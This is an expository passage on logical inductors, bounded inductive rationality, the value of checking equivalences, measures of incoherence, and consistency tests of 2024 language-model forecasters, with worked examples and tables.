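Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. By the same argument, no program can compute, for every pair of equivalent sentences and every margin, a day after which the two prices stay within that margin of each other.

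Suppose a program could compute a deadline after which the gap between any two provably equivalent sentences stays below any chosen margin. One could then find out whether arithmetic proves φ by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a margin, and a day after the deadline for that margin, on which the gap between φ and "1 + 1 = 2" is at least the margin.

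If φ is provable, the two sentences are equivalent and only the search for a proof can succeed. If φ is not provable, its price settles below $1 while the price of "1 + 1 = 2" approaches $1, so the search for a late gap succeeds. The two searches together would therefore always determine whether φ is provable. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

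For the easiest pairs, the definitions do imply how fast the agent's prices must converge. A trader can multiply its orders by 2<sup>*n*</sup> on day *n*, since writing that number takes only about *n* binary digits. If it trades on the price gap between φ and "not not φ", it gains 2<sup>*n*</sup> times the square of the gap each day, at no risk. To keep these gains finite, the agent must eventually hold the gap below 2<sup>−*n*/2</sup> dollars, though nothing determines the day from which this bound holds.

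### The agent must be slower than the bookies

The agent in this construction does far more computing than the traders it resists. Each day it must check its traders' budgets in every open world and then search for suitable prices. For 100 sentences priced in whole cents, there are more than 10<sup>200</sup> price lists to try. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and don't give a running time, which would depend on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractional prices.

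A cleverer construction might be faster, but it could not run in polynomial time. This follows from the definitions but is not one of the paper's stated theorems. If a program computed the agent's prices in polynomial time, a trader could run it before writing its order. Let χ<sub>*n*</sub> be the earlier sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. The trader computes the price, then buys a share if χ<sub>*n*</sub> is true and sells one otherwise.

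This trader satisfies the rule that orders must vary continuously with prices. It has already determined whether to buy or sell, so its order is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the prices. It gains at least 50 cents on each trade once the deductive process settles χ<sub>*n*</sub>. If it waits for each trade to settle before making another, it exploits the agent.

The existence of logical inductors thus shows that a slow agent can protect itself from faster bookies, but the argument about χ<sub>*n*</sub> shows that no polynomial-time agent is safe from polynomial-time bookies. This is awkward for the claim that being exploitable by an efficiently computable trader is irrational, because the criterion then can't separate rational polynomial-time agents from irrational ones. One could compare agents with much weaker bookies instead, such as traders limited to *n* steps on day *n*. But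 the known construction would still be slow, because its searches take exponential time however fast the traders are.

### A bookie with fresh keys

The bookie with two secret primes made 15 cents per pair by writing a sentence that the agent could connect to its partner only by factoring a large number. Suppose he now writes a new pair about the latest unemployment figure every day, using new and longer primes each time. The primes have to get longer because a polynomial time limit can include any constant, so some traders have enough time to factor every number of a fixed length. Whether the criterion protects the agent depends on how the bookie chooses the primes. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss this case, so the analysis below applies their definitions to it.

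If the bookie chooses his keys by tossing coins, no program can contain them all, because a program is finite and the list of keys is infinite. No program can even write his sentences, because the products are random too. He is therefore not a trader in the paper's sense, and his pairs are not an efficiently computable sequence. The agent can lose 15 cents on every pair forever and still be a logical inductor, although the bookie can prove after each trade that the loss was certain.

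He might instead use a program that turns one secret number, called a seed, into an endless series of primes. The seed and the program together fit inside one efficiently computable trader, so the agent must eventually stop losing to him, but this could take a very long time. If the seed has 256 binary digits, there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible versions of the trader, and at least half of them come after position 2<sup>255</sup> in any list. The paper's trading firm ignores the *k*th trader on its list until day *k*. For at least half of the possible seeds, it therefore ignores this bookie for more than 10<sup>76</sup> days, and his profits are safe until then unless another trader exploits the pattern.

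The agent could defeat even the coin-tossing bookie if it saw his order before setting its prices. The market maker would give the two sentences equal prices without factoring anything, as it does for any pair that a trader compares in this way. An agent that must post its prices first doesn't have this defence.

### Is polynomial time an arbitrary choice?

Garrabrant and colleagues say they based their criterion of rationality on polynomial time, rather than some other limit, for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit, such as *n*² steps, would give what they call "dumber" inductors that run faster.

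The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* states a theorem that a polynomial-time logical inductor's prices on a very sparse selection of days form an exponential-time logical inductor. The traders' time limit grows with the day number, so skipping most days gives them much longer to think about each remaining price list. The difference between polynomial and exponential time is thus partly a difference in how often the agent publishes its prices.

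These replies show that the method doesn't depend on one particular limit, but the choice of limit still affects which sentences must have similar prices by a given day. If traders had only *n* steps on day *n*, for example, the theorem would no longer cover a program that needs *n*² steps to write the day's pair. Each limit sets a different standard of agreement, and nothing in the mathematics makes any one of them the standard for rational agents.

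### Can a guarantee without a date guide anyone?

The criterion does not restrict the prices of an agent that will make only a million bets, because any million days of prices could be the start of a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they are describing an ideal. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly, but whose basic method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They suggest using a small set of simple traders on a limited subject and computing approximate prices, but they had not tested whether this would work well.

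In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) argue that no theory could specify what odds an agent with limited computing power should accept on a single conjecture, such as Goldbach's. A theory can only require the agent to learn from a series of problems. For example, if the binary digits of π are unpredictable in practice, a rational agent must eventually bet on remote digits at even odds, though it may start with different odds.

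Their own theory is about decisions instead of prices. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Each hypothesis also gives an option and a predicted reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it repeatedly, and may reject it only if the rewards keep falling short of the predictions. The theory doesn't specify which hypotheses the agent should consider, so it doesn't determine what the limit on computing time should be either.

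Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a given reward, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. Suppose a bookie offers such an agent the ten-cent book as a package every day, and the agent can always refuse. Its average loss per day must then approach zero, but its total loss can grow without limit. If one of its hypotheses always predicts a large reward for accepting, the agent has to keep testing that prediction, losing ten cents each time, although the tests can become very rare. By contrast, a logical inductor's total losses to any one efficient trader with limited risk have an upper limit.

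Rejecting the demand for exact odds on a single conjecture is reasonable, but the polynomial-time criterion then can't support the classical verdict that a particular price gap is irrational. No finite record of prices can violate the criterion, so it applies only to the method an agent uses to set prices.

### Is the standard too lenient?

The criterion allows any finite loss, and any loss to a trader that takes unlimited risks. The second exemption matters little for efficiently computable sequences of equivalent pairs, because a trader that risks only a dollar can force the gaps in value within the pairs towards zero.

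Garrabrant and colleagues also defend the criterion by its consequences. They designed it only so that a computer could carry it out and no efficient bookie could exploit the agent in practice. They then derived ten other properties that earlier writers had wanted, including coherence in the limit and a form of calibration (roughly, that 80% of the sentences priced at $0.80 are true). They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning.

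The tolerance for finite losses is also hard to avoid, because only a logically omniscient agent could cap the winnings of all traders at a single sum, such as a million dollars. A trader's program can contain any one theorem and an order to buy a billion shares in it on the first day. If the agent prices that theorem at $0.99, the trader makes $10 million. Since the order could be of any size, the agent could keep to the cap only by pricing every theorem at $1 from the first day.

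## Choosing between differently described options, and when checking is worth its cost

Suppose someone offers an agent a daily choice between 60 cents and the output of a slow program, paid in dollars. The program always returns 0.7, but the agent would need years to run it, while the person making the offer has a faster computer. "The program's output" is therefore another description of 70 cents, and an agent that keeps taking the 60 cents gives up ten cents a day, even if no bookie trades with it. Under the theory of bounded inductive rationality, which Oesterheld and colleagues developed for repeated choices of this kind, the agent must learn to stop taking the 60 cents.

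### Estimates, promises and records

In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, and each hypothesis, which is a program, also picks an option and predicts its reward. This prediction is the hypothesis's *promise*. Estimates and rewards are numbers from 0 to 1. The theory's two requirements, stated exactly, are as follows.

1. The agent must not overestimate on average. Add up its estimates, subtract its rewards, and divide by the number of rounds so far. For any positive margin, this average must eventually stay below the margin.
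2. The agent must have grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. It *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than its own estimate, and it *tests* one by choosing the option that the hypothesis picked. A hypothesis's *record* is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised for them. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, that record must fall without limit.

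One hypothesis, *h*, always picks the program's output and promises 0.7. It runs quickly because it gives the same answer every day without running the slow program. Its record stays at zero whether or not the agent tests it, since every test yields exactly the promised 0.7. The agent can therefore reject *h* only finitely often.

| Agent's policy | Average estimate | Average reward | Requirement it breaks |
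|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 60 cents and estimates 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | The second, by rejecting *h* every day |
| Takes the 60 cents and estimates 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | The first |
| Takes the program's output and estimates 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Neither |

From some day on, the agent's estimates must be at least 0.7. To avoid overestimating, it must also earn 70 cents a day on average, so the share of days on which it takes the program's output must approach 100%.

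The same reasoning applies to a swap between two descriptions. Suppose the agent can either keep the program's output or pay a cent to exchange it for "70 cents". An agent that undervalued the program would pay. But *h* still promises 0.7 for keeping the output, and the exchange yields only 0.69, so the agent must learn to stop paying on all but a vanishing share of days. The payments from its tests are enough for it to learn this without a proof that the program always returns 0.7.

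If the second option instead pays a dollar when a remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing when it is 0, a fast hypothesis may be unable to predict the payment. A logically omniscient agent would take the digit whenever it was 1 and the 60 cents otherwise, averaging 80 cents if ones and zeros were equally common. For an agent that can't predict the digits, a hypothesis that picks the digit and promises 49 cents gains about a penny per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises 60 cents, because it loses about ten cents per test. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent must come to earn at least the average reward of such an unpredictable option. It learns to take the digit when the sure payment is below 50 cents and the sure payment when it is higher. When the digit is 1, the agent may still value "the digit" at half as much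 as "one", even though the two are equivalent.

### An auction among hypotheses

A program can meet both requirements by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with a balance of zero and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder picked and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, and every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money when it wins, and must then wait for its allowance before it can win again. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, so it is enough for the average allowance per round to shrink to zero.

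In one version the paper suggests, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) dollars on day *n*. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always picks the 60 cents and promises 0.6. If *h* is third and nobody else bids higher, *h* needs about 124 days to save enough to outbid the first. Its first win pays it 70 cents, and from then on it can bid its full promise. If *h* is tenth, it must wait more than 10<sup>25</sup> days. An allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*²) dollars would cut that wait to less than 1,000 days, but by then the agent might have overestimated by as much as ten cents a day on average, compared with about one cent under the smaller allowance.

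This agent needs far less computation than the known logical inductor. For simplicity, Oesterheld and colleagues mostly give all hypotheses a time limit proportional to some function of the day number *n*, such as *n*². The agent then needs *n*² steps multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Without this extra factor, some hypothesis would have time to compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and predict the maximum reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1, without ever testing it.

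### What the guarantee covers

The theorem on guaranteed payoffs generalises the example. Suppose a fast program can identify one option in each round and compute a reward that the agent is certain to receive by choosing it. In the long run, the agent's average reward must then be at least the average of those guaranteed amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that picks the guaranteed option and promises the guaranteed amount. The hypothesis's record can never become negative, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

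Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money, although only the average loss has to approach zero, as with the daily offer of the ten-cent book. The guarantee also applies to only one round at a time, because the agent learns to maximise only the current reward. Suppose that on every odd day it can take 50 cents, or take 60 cents and receive 30 cents the next day instead of 50. It learns to take the 60 cents, and so averages 45 cents a day instead of 50. A bookie who spreads a scheme over two rounds can therefore still profit from it every time.

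The theory doesn't define rewards for options that the agent passes over. Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind cases such as a choice between 50 cents and an option that pays a dollar only if the agent's program takes the 50 cents in that round. The second option seems to be worth a dollar if the agent passes it over and nothing if the agent takes it, so an agent that knew its choice and all the rewards in advance would contradict itself. Under their theory, the agent just learns to take the 50 cents.

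The agent estimates only the reward of the option it chooses, so it has no complete set of estimates that could be coherent or incoherent. The paper leaves open whether a modified theory could imply the kinds of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors. The theory also sets no standard for a single decision, so an agent that meets an unfamiliar program only once must decide some other way whether to investigate it.

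### Savage's question and Good's theorem

After his complaint about bets on remote digits of π, Savage asked in 1967 whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox but was "unable to demonstrate" it.

I. J. Good published a theorem in the same year that supplies half of an answer. Suppose an agent can choose an option now, or first learn which of several possible results E₁, …, E<sub>*k*</sub> is true and then choose. If V(*a*) is the expected value of option *a*, and V(*a* | E<sub>*i*</sub>) is its expected value after the agent learns E<sub>*i*</sub>, then

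Σ<sub>*i*</sub> P(E<sub>*i*</sub>) × max<sub>*a*</sub> V(*a* | E<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> V(*a*).

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The option that looks best now will still be available after any result, and averaging its value over the results gives the right side. Switching to a better option after some of the results can only raise that average. The value of free information is therefore never negative, and it is positive if the agent thinks the information might lead to a better choice. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated Good's argument in 1931.

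Good's theorem has exceptions when stated without its assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". For example, learning first could harm the agent if a bookie withdrew a good offer on seeing the agent reach for a calculator.

Following a suggestion of Hacking's, Pettigrew applies the theorem to logic. The possible results are the possible outcomes of a piece of reasoning, each of which would rule out some of the agent's personally possible worlds. Reasoning has a cost in time and effort, and an agent ought to do it if the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by more than that cost. An agent that then fails to do the reasoning can be criticised as irrational, even if its prices satisfy Personal Probabilism.

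### What a check is worth

Let φ be "Program A prints 1" and ψ be "Program B prints 1". Both programs eventually stop, so arithmetic proves or refutes each sentence, and the two are equivalent relative to arithmetic exactly when they have the same truth value. The agent prices φ at $0.50 and ψ at $0.60 and thinks the probability that they are equivalent is 0.8. A bookie offers it 100 pairs of the ten-cent book, which it must accept or reject as a package. The agent can pay $3 to find out whether the sentences are equivalent, but not whether they are true.

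The package loses $10 if the two sentences are equivalent, which the agent thinks is 80% likely. At the agent's own prices the package is worth zero overall, so the agent must expect to gain $40 on average if the sentences aren't equivalent, because 0.8 × $10 = 0.2 × $40.

| Agent's decision | If equivalent (0.8) | Average if not (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | −$10 | +$40 | $0 |
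| Refuse without checking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check, then accept only if not equivalent | −$3 | +$37 | +$5 |

The check is worth $8 before its cost, so the agent should buy it for $3. If the check cost $9, the agent should not buy it, and could reasonably accept the package even if that guaranteed a $10 loss.

In general, let *s* be the number of pairs, *g* the price gap, *e* the probability that the sentences are equivalent, and *c* the cost of checking. The agent should check if

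*e* × *s* × *g* > *c*.

At $3 a check, the package must contain at least 38 pairs. A bookie who has to pay for failed searches also breaks even when *e* × *s* × *g* equals *c*. So if the agent and the bookie have the same suspicions and the same computing costs, searching for the equivalence is worthwhile for the agent whenever it is worthwhile for the bookie. An agent that loses to such a bookie has usually neglected a check worth making. Losing to the bookie with the secret primes is more excusable, because that bookie doesn't need to search.

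Checking is worth little when the agent is already nearly sure that two sentences are equivalent. To avoid the three-trade book, the agent must keep its price gap at or below the probability that the sentences differ, 1 − *e*. The check is therefore worth at most *e* × (1 − *e*) dollars per pair, which is 25 cents when the agent is 50% sure of equivalence and less than a cent when it is 99% sure.

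The value of checking is less definite if the agent has never priced the claim that φ and ψ are equivalent. Its prices of $0.50 and $0.60 fit many sets of weights on the four worlds, and the total weight on the worlds where the sentences agree can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Checking 100 pairs is then worth between $1 and $9. On Pettigrew's proposal, an option is mandatory only if it is best under every set of weights that fits the agent's prices, so the agent must buy the check if it costs 50 cents but not if it costs $3.

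### When is ignorance of logic irrational?

Eells wanted a measure of logical complexity, but Pettigrew uses the effort the reasoning would take the particular person. He thinks he would be irrational to doubt De Morgan's laws, which relate "not" to "and" and "or", because he has worked through the proof about a hundred times. A first-year student who doubted them might not be irrational, because checking them would take the student far more effort.

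The rule also explains why an ideal agent must know every logical truth but not every fact, an asymmetry Garber thought absurd. According to Pettigrew, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power can reason without using up any resources, so by Good's theorem it must learn every logical truth. It would still have to use some resources to count the volumes in the Library of Congress, so the theorem doesn't require it to learn how many there are.

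Pettigrew uses a second version of Good's theorem, in which accuracy takes the place of money, to answer the objection that somebody with no money at stake would then be free to ignore even obvious truths. With the prices above and the same 0.8 probability of equivalence, the agent expects its two prices to have a total squared error of 0.49. It expects that checking and updating would reduce this to about 0.47, which is a reason to check even if nobody offers a bet. But to decide whether the improvement is worth $3, the agent needs an exchange rate between accuracy and money, and Pettigrew doesn't supply one.

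### Deciding whether to think

Pettigrew's rule requires comparing the benefit of a check with its cost, and that comparison also takes thought. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, raises this difficulty as a challenge to economists. If people choose imperfect actions because finding the best one is too costly, it seems inconsistent to assume that they find the best way of deciding. Adding a further decision about how to decide only raises the same problem for that decision.

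In his example, somebody can have $100 or a box. The box is empty if a certain 500-digit number is prime and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose they think a prime is as likely as not. Knowing the answer would let them average $150 instead of $100, so a test is worth up to $50. But they don't know whether a test would cost $10 or $200. If these are equally likely, the average cost is $105, and testing looks like a bad idea. A $5 book on algorithms would tell them which it is. Half the time they would then buy a $10 test and come out $40 ahead, so the book is worth $20 and they should buy it. They might also wonder whether it is worth an hour's search to find a suitable book, and so on. (An ordinary computer can now test a 500-digit number in moments, so anybody who skipped the test because they expected it to cost $200 would have been badly mistaken about the cost.)

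Lipman tries to describe a set of options so complete that the regress stops. He starts with the actions themselves, then adds every procedure for investigating them, every procedure for investigating those procedures, and so on. Even infinitely many such levels leave something out, such as a procedure that investigates every level in turn. Lipman therefore adds further levels, numbered by the infinite ordinals. He proves that, as long as no single computation reveals too much, this process eventually reaches a set that already contains every way of investigating its own members. The person then picks whichever option in that set seems best to them and doesn't have to work through the levels, because Lipman does that in building the model.

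Lipman's result shows that it is consistent to assume that a limited reasoner chooses the best available way of deciding, but it gives the reasoner little help. The proof doesn't show how to construct the complete set, and Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The proof also takes people's impressions of their options as given, however inaccurate. Somebody who wrongly believes that a test costs $200 is choosing optimally in Lipman's sense, so his result can't support Pettigrew's criticism of people who think too little.

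Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, gives a different reply. He starts from people's preferences and works out which impossible worlds a theorist must include to describe them as maximising expected value. If somebody prefers $100 to a box that must, by arithmetic, contain $200, the description includes an impossible world in which the box is empty. On this approach it makes no sense to ask how the person could do such a difficult optimisation, because it is only a theorist's summary of what they do. This removes the regress from a theory that describes choices, but not from a rule that tells people when to think. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, counts the regress among the reasons to question whether optimising is enough for rationality.

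Deciding whether to check often takes much less effort than choosing between the options. An agent can decide whether a $3 check is worthwhile by multiplying the stake, the price gap and the probability of equivalence, which takes a few seconds. The least reliable input is the probability, which may be little better than a guess.

An agent that faces many similar packages can learn when to check without estimating that probability. In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, "check first, then accept only if the sentences aren't equivalent" can be a single option, whose reward is the agent's net result after paying for the check (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1). Suppose this option averages $5 per package, and nobody can predict which packages will do better. A hypothesis that picks it and promises slightly less than $5 will build up a good record, and an agent that never checks will have to start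 checking. Oesterheld and colleagues don't apply their theory to the regress, and it doesn't count the time the agent spends running the auction. But under their theory, an agent can adopt a rule about when to think because the rule has worked well, without justifying it by a further calculation.

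## Measuring incoherence in theory, in prediction markets and in language-model forecasts

An agent that prices φ at $0.50 and "not not φ" at $0.51 violates the probability axioms, and so does one that prices them at $0.05 and $0.95. The classical Dutch book argument applies equally to both. But if every limited reasoner prices some equivalent sentences differently, the size of the gaps matters, both to an agent deciding which gaps to look for and to anyone comparing real forecasters.

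### Dividing the loss by the stakes

The sure loss alone is a poor measure of incoherence because it grows with the number of pairs the bookie trades, even if the agent's prices stay the same. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) therefore divide the sure loss by the money at risk. They imagine that each side puts into escrow the most it could lose on each bet.

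In the ten-cent book, the agent could lose 50 cents on the share it sells and 60 cents on the share it buys, so its escrow is $1.10. The bookie could lose 50 cents on the first share and 40 cents on the second, so its escrow is 90 cents.

| Sure loss divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's escrow (the *rate of loss*) | $0.10 / $1.10 | 9.1% |
| The bookie's escrow (the *rate of profit*) | $0.10 / $0.90 | 11.1% |
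| Both escrows together | $0.10 / $2.00 | 5.0% |

For a price gap of *g*, the two escrows are 1 + *g* and 1 − *g* dollars per pair. All three results therefore depend only on the gap, and prices of $0.01 and $0.11 give the same rates as $0.50 and $0.60.

With more sentences, the bookie has to choose the trades with the highest rate of profit, which may not be the trades that win the most money. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, give the example of three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, priced at $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20. A bookie who sells the agent a share in each collects $1.50 and pays out $1, for a sure gain of 50 cents on an escrow of $1.50, or 33%. Selling only the two more expensive shares guarantees just 30 cents but needs an escrow of only 70 cents, so the rate of profit is 43%.

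These rates measure an agent's worst mistake, not how many mistakes it makes. An agent with a hundred unrelated ten-cent gaps has the same rates as an agent with one, because the extra pairs increase the loss and the escrow in proportion. If 99 of the gaps were nine cents instead, the bookie would leave those pairs out and the rates would stay the same. Dividing the loss by the largest single bet takes the number of gaps into account. With bets of one share each, the agent with one gap then scores $0.10 and the agent with a hundred scores $10. This total is more useful for judging an agent's prices as a whole, though an agent deciding what to check next would learn more from its worst gap.

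### Rates of incoherence in mathematics

Twenty years later, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, proposed using these rates to guide people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. They were responding to Savage's question about how a theory of probability can allow someone to learn just by thinking. One existing answer is to let an agent price some sentences without pricing all their logical combinations. Another is I. J. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an imaginary assistant who withholds some of the evidence from the statistician. With a rate of incoherence, one can keep the classical standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it.

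The choice of which escrow to divide by greatly affects the result. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 and the agent prices that sentence at $0.10. A bookie who has computed the digit buys a share and is certain to gain 90 cents. The agent loses its whole escrow of 90 cents, so its rate of loss is 100%. If it had priced the sentence at $0.99, it would have lost one cent out of an escrow of one cent, which is also 100%. The rate of loss is therefore the same for an agent that is nearly sure of a theorem and one that has no idea whether it is true. The rate of profit, which divides by the bookie's escrow, distinguishes them, since it is 900% at the lower price and about 1% at the higher one. Dividing by the sum of the two escrows gives 90% and 1%.

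An agent that can't remove its incoherence can still avoid increasing it. Suppose it prices φ at $0.50 and "not φ" at $0.40, so a bookie can buy both shares for $0.90 and collect $1. The agent must now price ψ, which is equivalent to φ. A theorem of Schervish and colleagues implies that any price between $0.50 and $0.60 leaves the bookie's best rate of profit at 11.1%. A price of $0.65 would raise it to 17.6%, because the bookie could then buy φ and sell ψ.

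They prove a similar result about conditional bets, which the bookie cancels if some condition fails. If an agent's prices for a set of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to less than $1, it can price these conditional bets by the usual ratio of probabilities without raising the bookie's rate of profit. An agent with incoherent prices for the digits of π could therefore use this ratio to plan how it will respond to a partial calculation.

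However, the agent can't use the rate to decide whether the calculation is worth doing, because it has to know the digit before it can work out how incoherent its price for the digit is.

### Is it better to be closer to coherence?

The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, argues that agents benefit from becoming less incoherent even if they never become coherent. According to Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, she holds that there is always some way of moving incoherent prices towards coherence that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and also reduces the agent's exposure to Dutch books.

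If an agent prices two equivalent sentences at $0.50 and $0.60, the nearest coherent prices are both $0.55. If the agent moves only part of the way, to $0.52 and $0.58, the sure loss on a pair falls from ten cents to six. The total squared error falls from 0.410 to 0.407 if the sentences are true, and from 0.610 to 0.607 if they are false.

The rate of sure loss, meaning the loss as a fraction of both escrows, falls as the agent's prices move in a straight line towards any coherent price list. This rate equals the smallest limit on individual price changes that still lets the agent reach coherence. For the ten-cent book, it is five cents, or 5% of a dollar share. Moving halfway to a coherent list at least halves the changes still needed, and therefore the rate.

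Other moves can bring prices closer to coherence and still make the worst loss larger. Suppose an agent prices the sentences in each of two unrelated equivalent pairs ten cents apart, then changes the gaps to twelve cents and zero. Its prices are now closer to the nearest coherent list in ordinary geometric distance (about 0.085 away instead of 0.1). But a bookie who trades only the pair that still has a gap can win 6% of both escrows combined, up from 5%.

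Konek objects that a smaller sure loss may not make prices more useful. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he is 20% confident of heads and only 20% confident of tails. The nearest coherent opinion is 50% for each. Moving towards it is guaranteed to improve his accuracy and shrink his sure loss, but it also moves his confidence in heads away from the 20% chance he knows to be correct.

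| Bet | Heads | Tails | Average at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua uses his 20% confidence in heads, he chooses G, which is the better bet. If that confidence rises above a third, he switches to F. He would do better to keep his confidence in heads at 20% and raise his confidence in tails towards 80%. This also reduces his sure loss and uses what he knows about the coin.

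The same problem can arise with equivalent sentences. If the agent's $0.50 for φ comes from years of data on bridge construction and its $0.60 for "not not φ" is a guess, setting both to $0.55 would worsen the well-supported price to improve the guess. To fix this, Konek measures how well prices guide decisions in general, using the same kind of scoring rules that philosophers use for accuracy. He shows that if the rules for accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of moving toward coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

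Boris Babic thinks that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. For example, two agents know nothing about the 87,653rd digit of π. Each puts 90 cents on an arbitrary guess, one on 7 and the other on 9, and about a cent on each of the other digits. If the digit is 7, the first agent can lose at most 10% of both escrows, while the second can lose 99%. The first agent's prices are far closer to coherence with arithmetic, but it reasoned no better.

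### Asking a language model the same question twice

Researchers have used the idea of a guaranteed trading profit to test language-model forecasters. A forecast about 2028 can't be scored for accuracy until 2028, but anyone can check today whether a model gives the same probability to two versions of a question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated test of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

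They started with questions whose answers were known, 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model, GPT-4o, had written from news articles or adapted from such questions. They also generated 900 questions about events up to 2028. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as a paraphrase, a negation, or a question about whether two events would both happen. They used another call to the model to reject sets in which the intended logical relation didn't hold.

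Paleka and colleagues tested eight models on ten kinds of logical relation, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The models received each question separately and gave a probability for each.

Paraphrases test equivalence directly. The other relations test other laws of probability, such as the rule that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

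### A trader who moves the price

To score the answers, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader dealing with a market maker whose initial prices are the forecaster's probabilities. The market maker follows Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule, so its prices move as the trader buys and sells. If prices stayed fixed, the trader could make unlimited profit from any inconsistency by repeating the same trade.

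If the forecaster gives *p* and *q* to two equivalent questions, the trader does best by moving both prices to a common value in between. The guaranteed profit is then

−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))) dollars.

At prices of $0.50 and $0.60, the common value is about $0.55 and the trader makes one cent. The bookie in the ten-cent book made more because the agent's prices stayed fixed while the bookie traded a whole share of each sentence. Near even odds, the trader's profit is roughly the square of the price gap, like the winnings of Garrabrant and colleagues' trader, which trades φ against "not not φ".

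A gap of the same size earns the trader more when the prices are near $0 or $1. Prices of $0.01 and $0.11 give the trader 5.7 cents, more than five times as much as prices of $0.50 and $0.60, although the rates of loss and profit are the same for both pairs. This seems right for forecasts, since the difference between a 1% risk and an 11% risk usually matters.

Paleka and colleagues count a forecaster as failing a check if the trader could guarantee a profit of at least one cent. For paraphrases near even odds, that profit requires a gap between the two forecasts almost exactly as large as the one in the ten-cent book. They also use a statistical test of whether random noise in the forecasts could explain the inconsistency, with a threshold chosen to be about equally strict.

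### How often paraphrases got different answers

The table gives the percentage of checks that three OpenAI models, used as forecasters, failed under the trading measure. One of them, o1-mini, was among OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering.

| Relation | o1-mini, questions from forecasting sites | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o-mini, news questions | GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, 2028 questions |
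|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| One event implies another | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Both events, from a conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 88% | 66% |

The reasoning model did worse on paraphrases than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Its average score on the questions from forecasting sites was seven cents, which is what the trader would make from probabilities of 37% and 63%. Implication checks are easier to pass because they require only that one probability be no higher than another, while paraphrase checks require the two to be equal.

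Differences in wording may not have caused these failures. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster may answer the same question differently on different runs, and they did not estimate how much each model's answers varied between runs. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly without the checking model detecting it. Since each forecaster saw one question at a time, the test doesn't show whether it would have recognised the equivalence if it had seen both. A person who gave different answers on different days might have been inattentive.

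All of the models date from 2024. The failure rates describe that generation and are not evidence about the much stronger models available now.

The testers needed very little effort to find these equivalences because they created them, just as a bookie who starts from φ and rewrites it never has to search. The forecaster could find an inconsistency only by inventing its own rewording and answering that too.

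### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the actual outcomes (lower is better). They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question.

| Relation | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
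|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Both events, from a conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten relations combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

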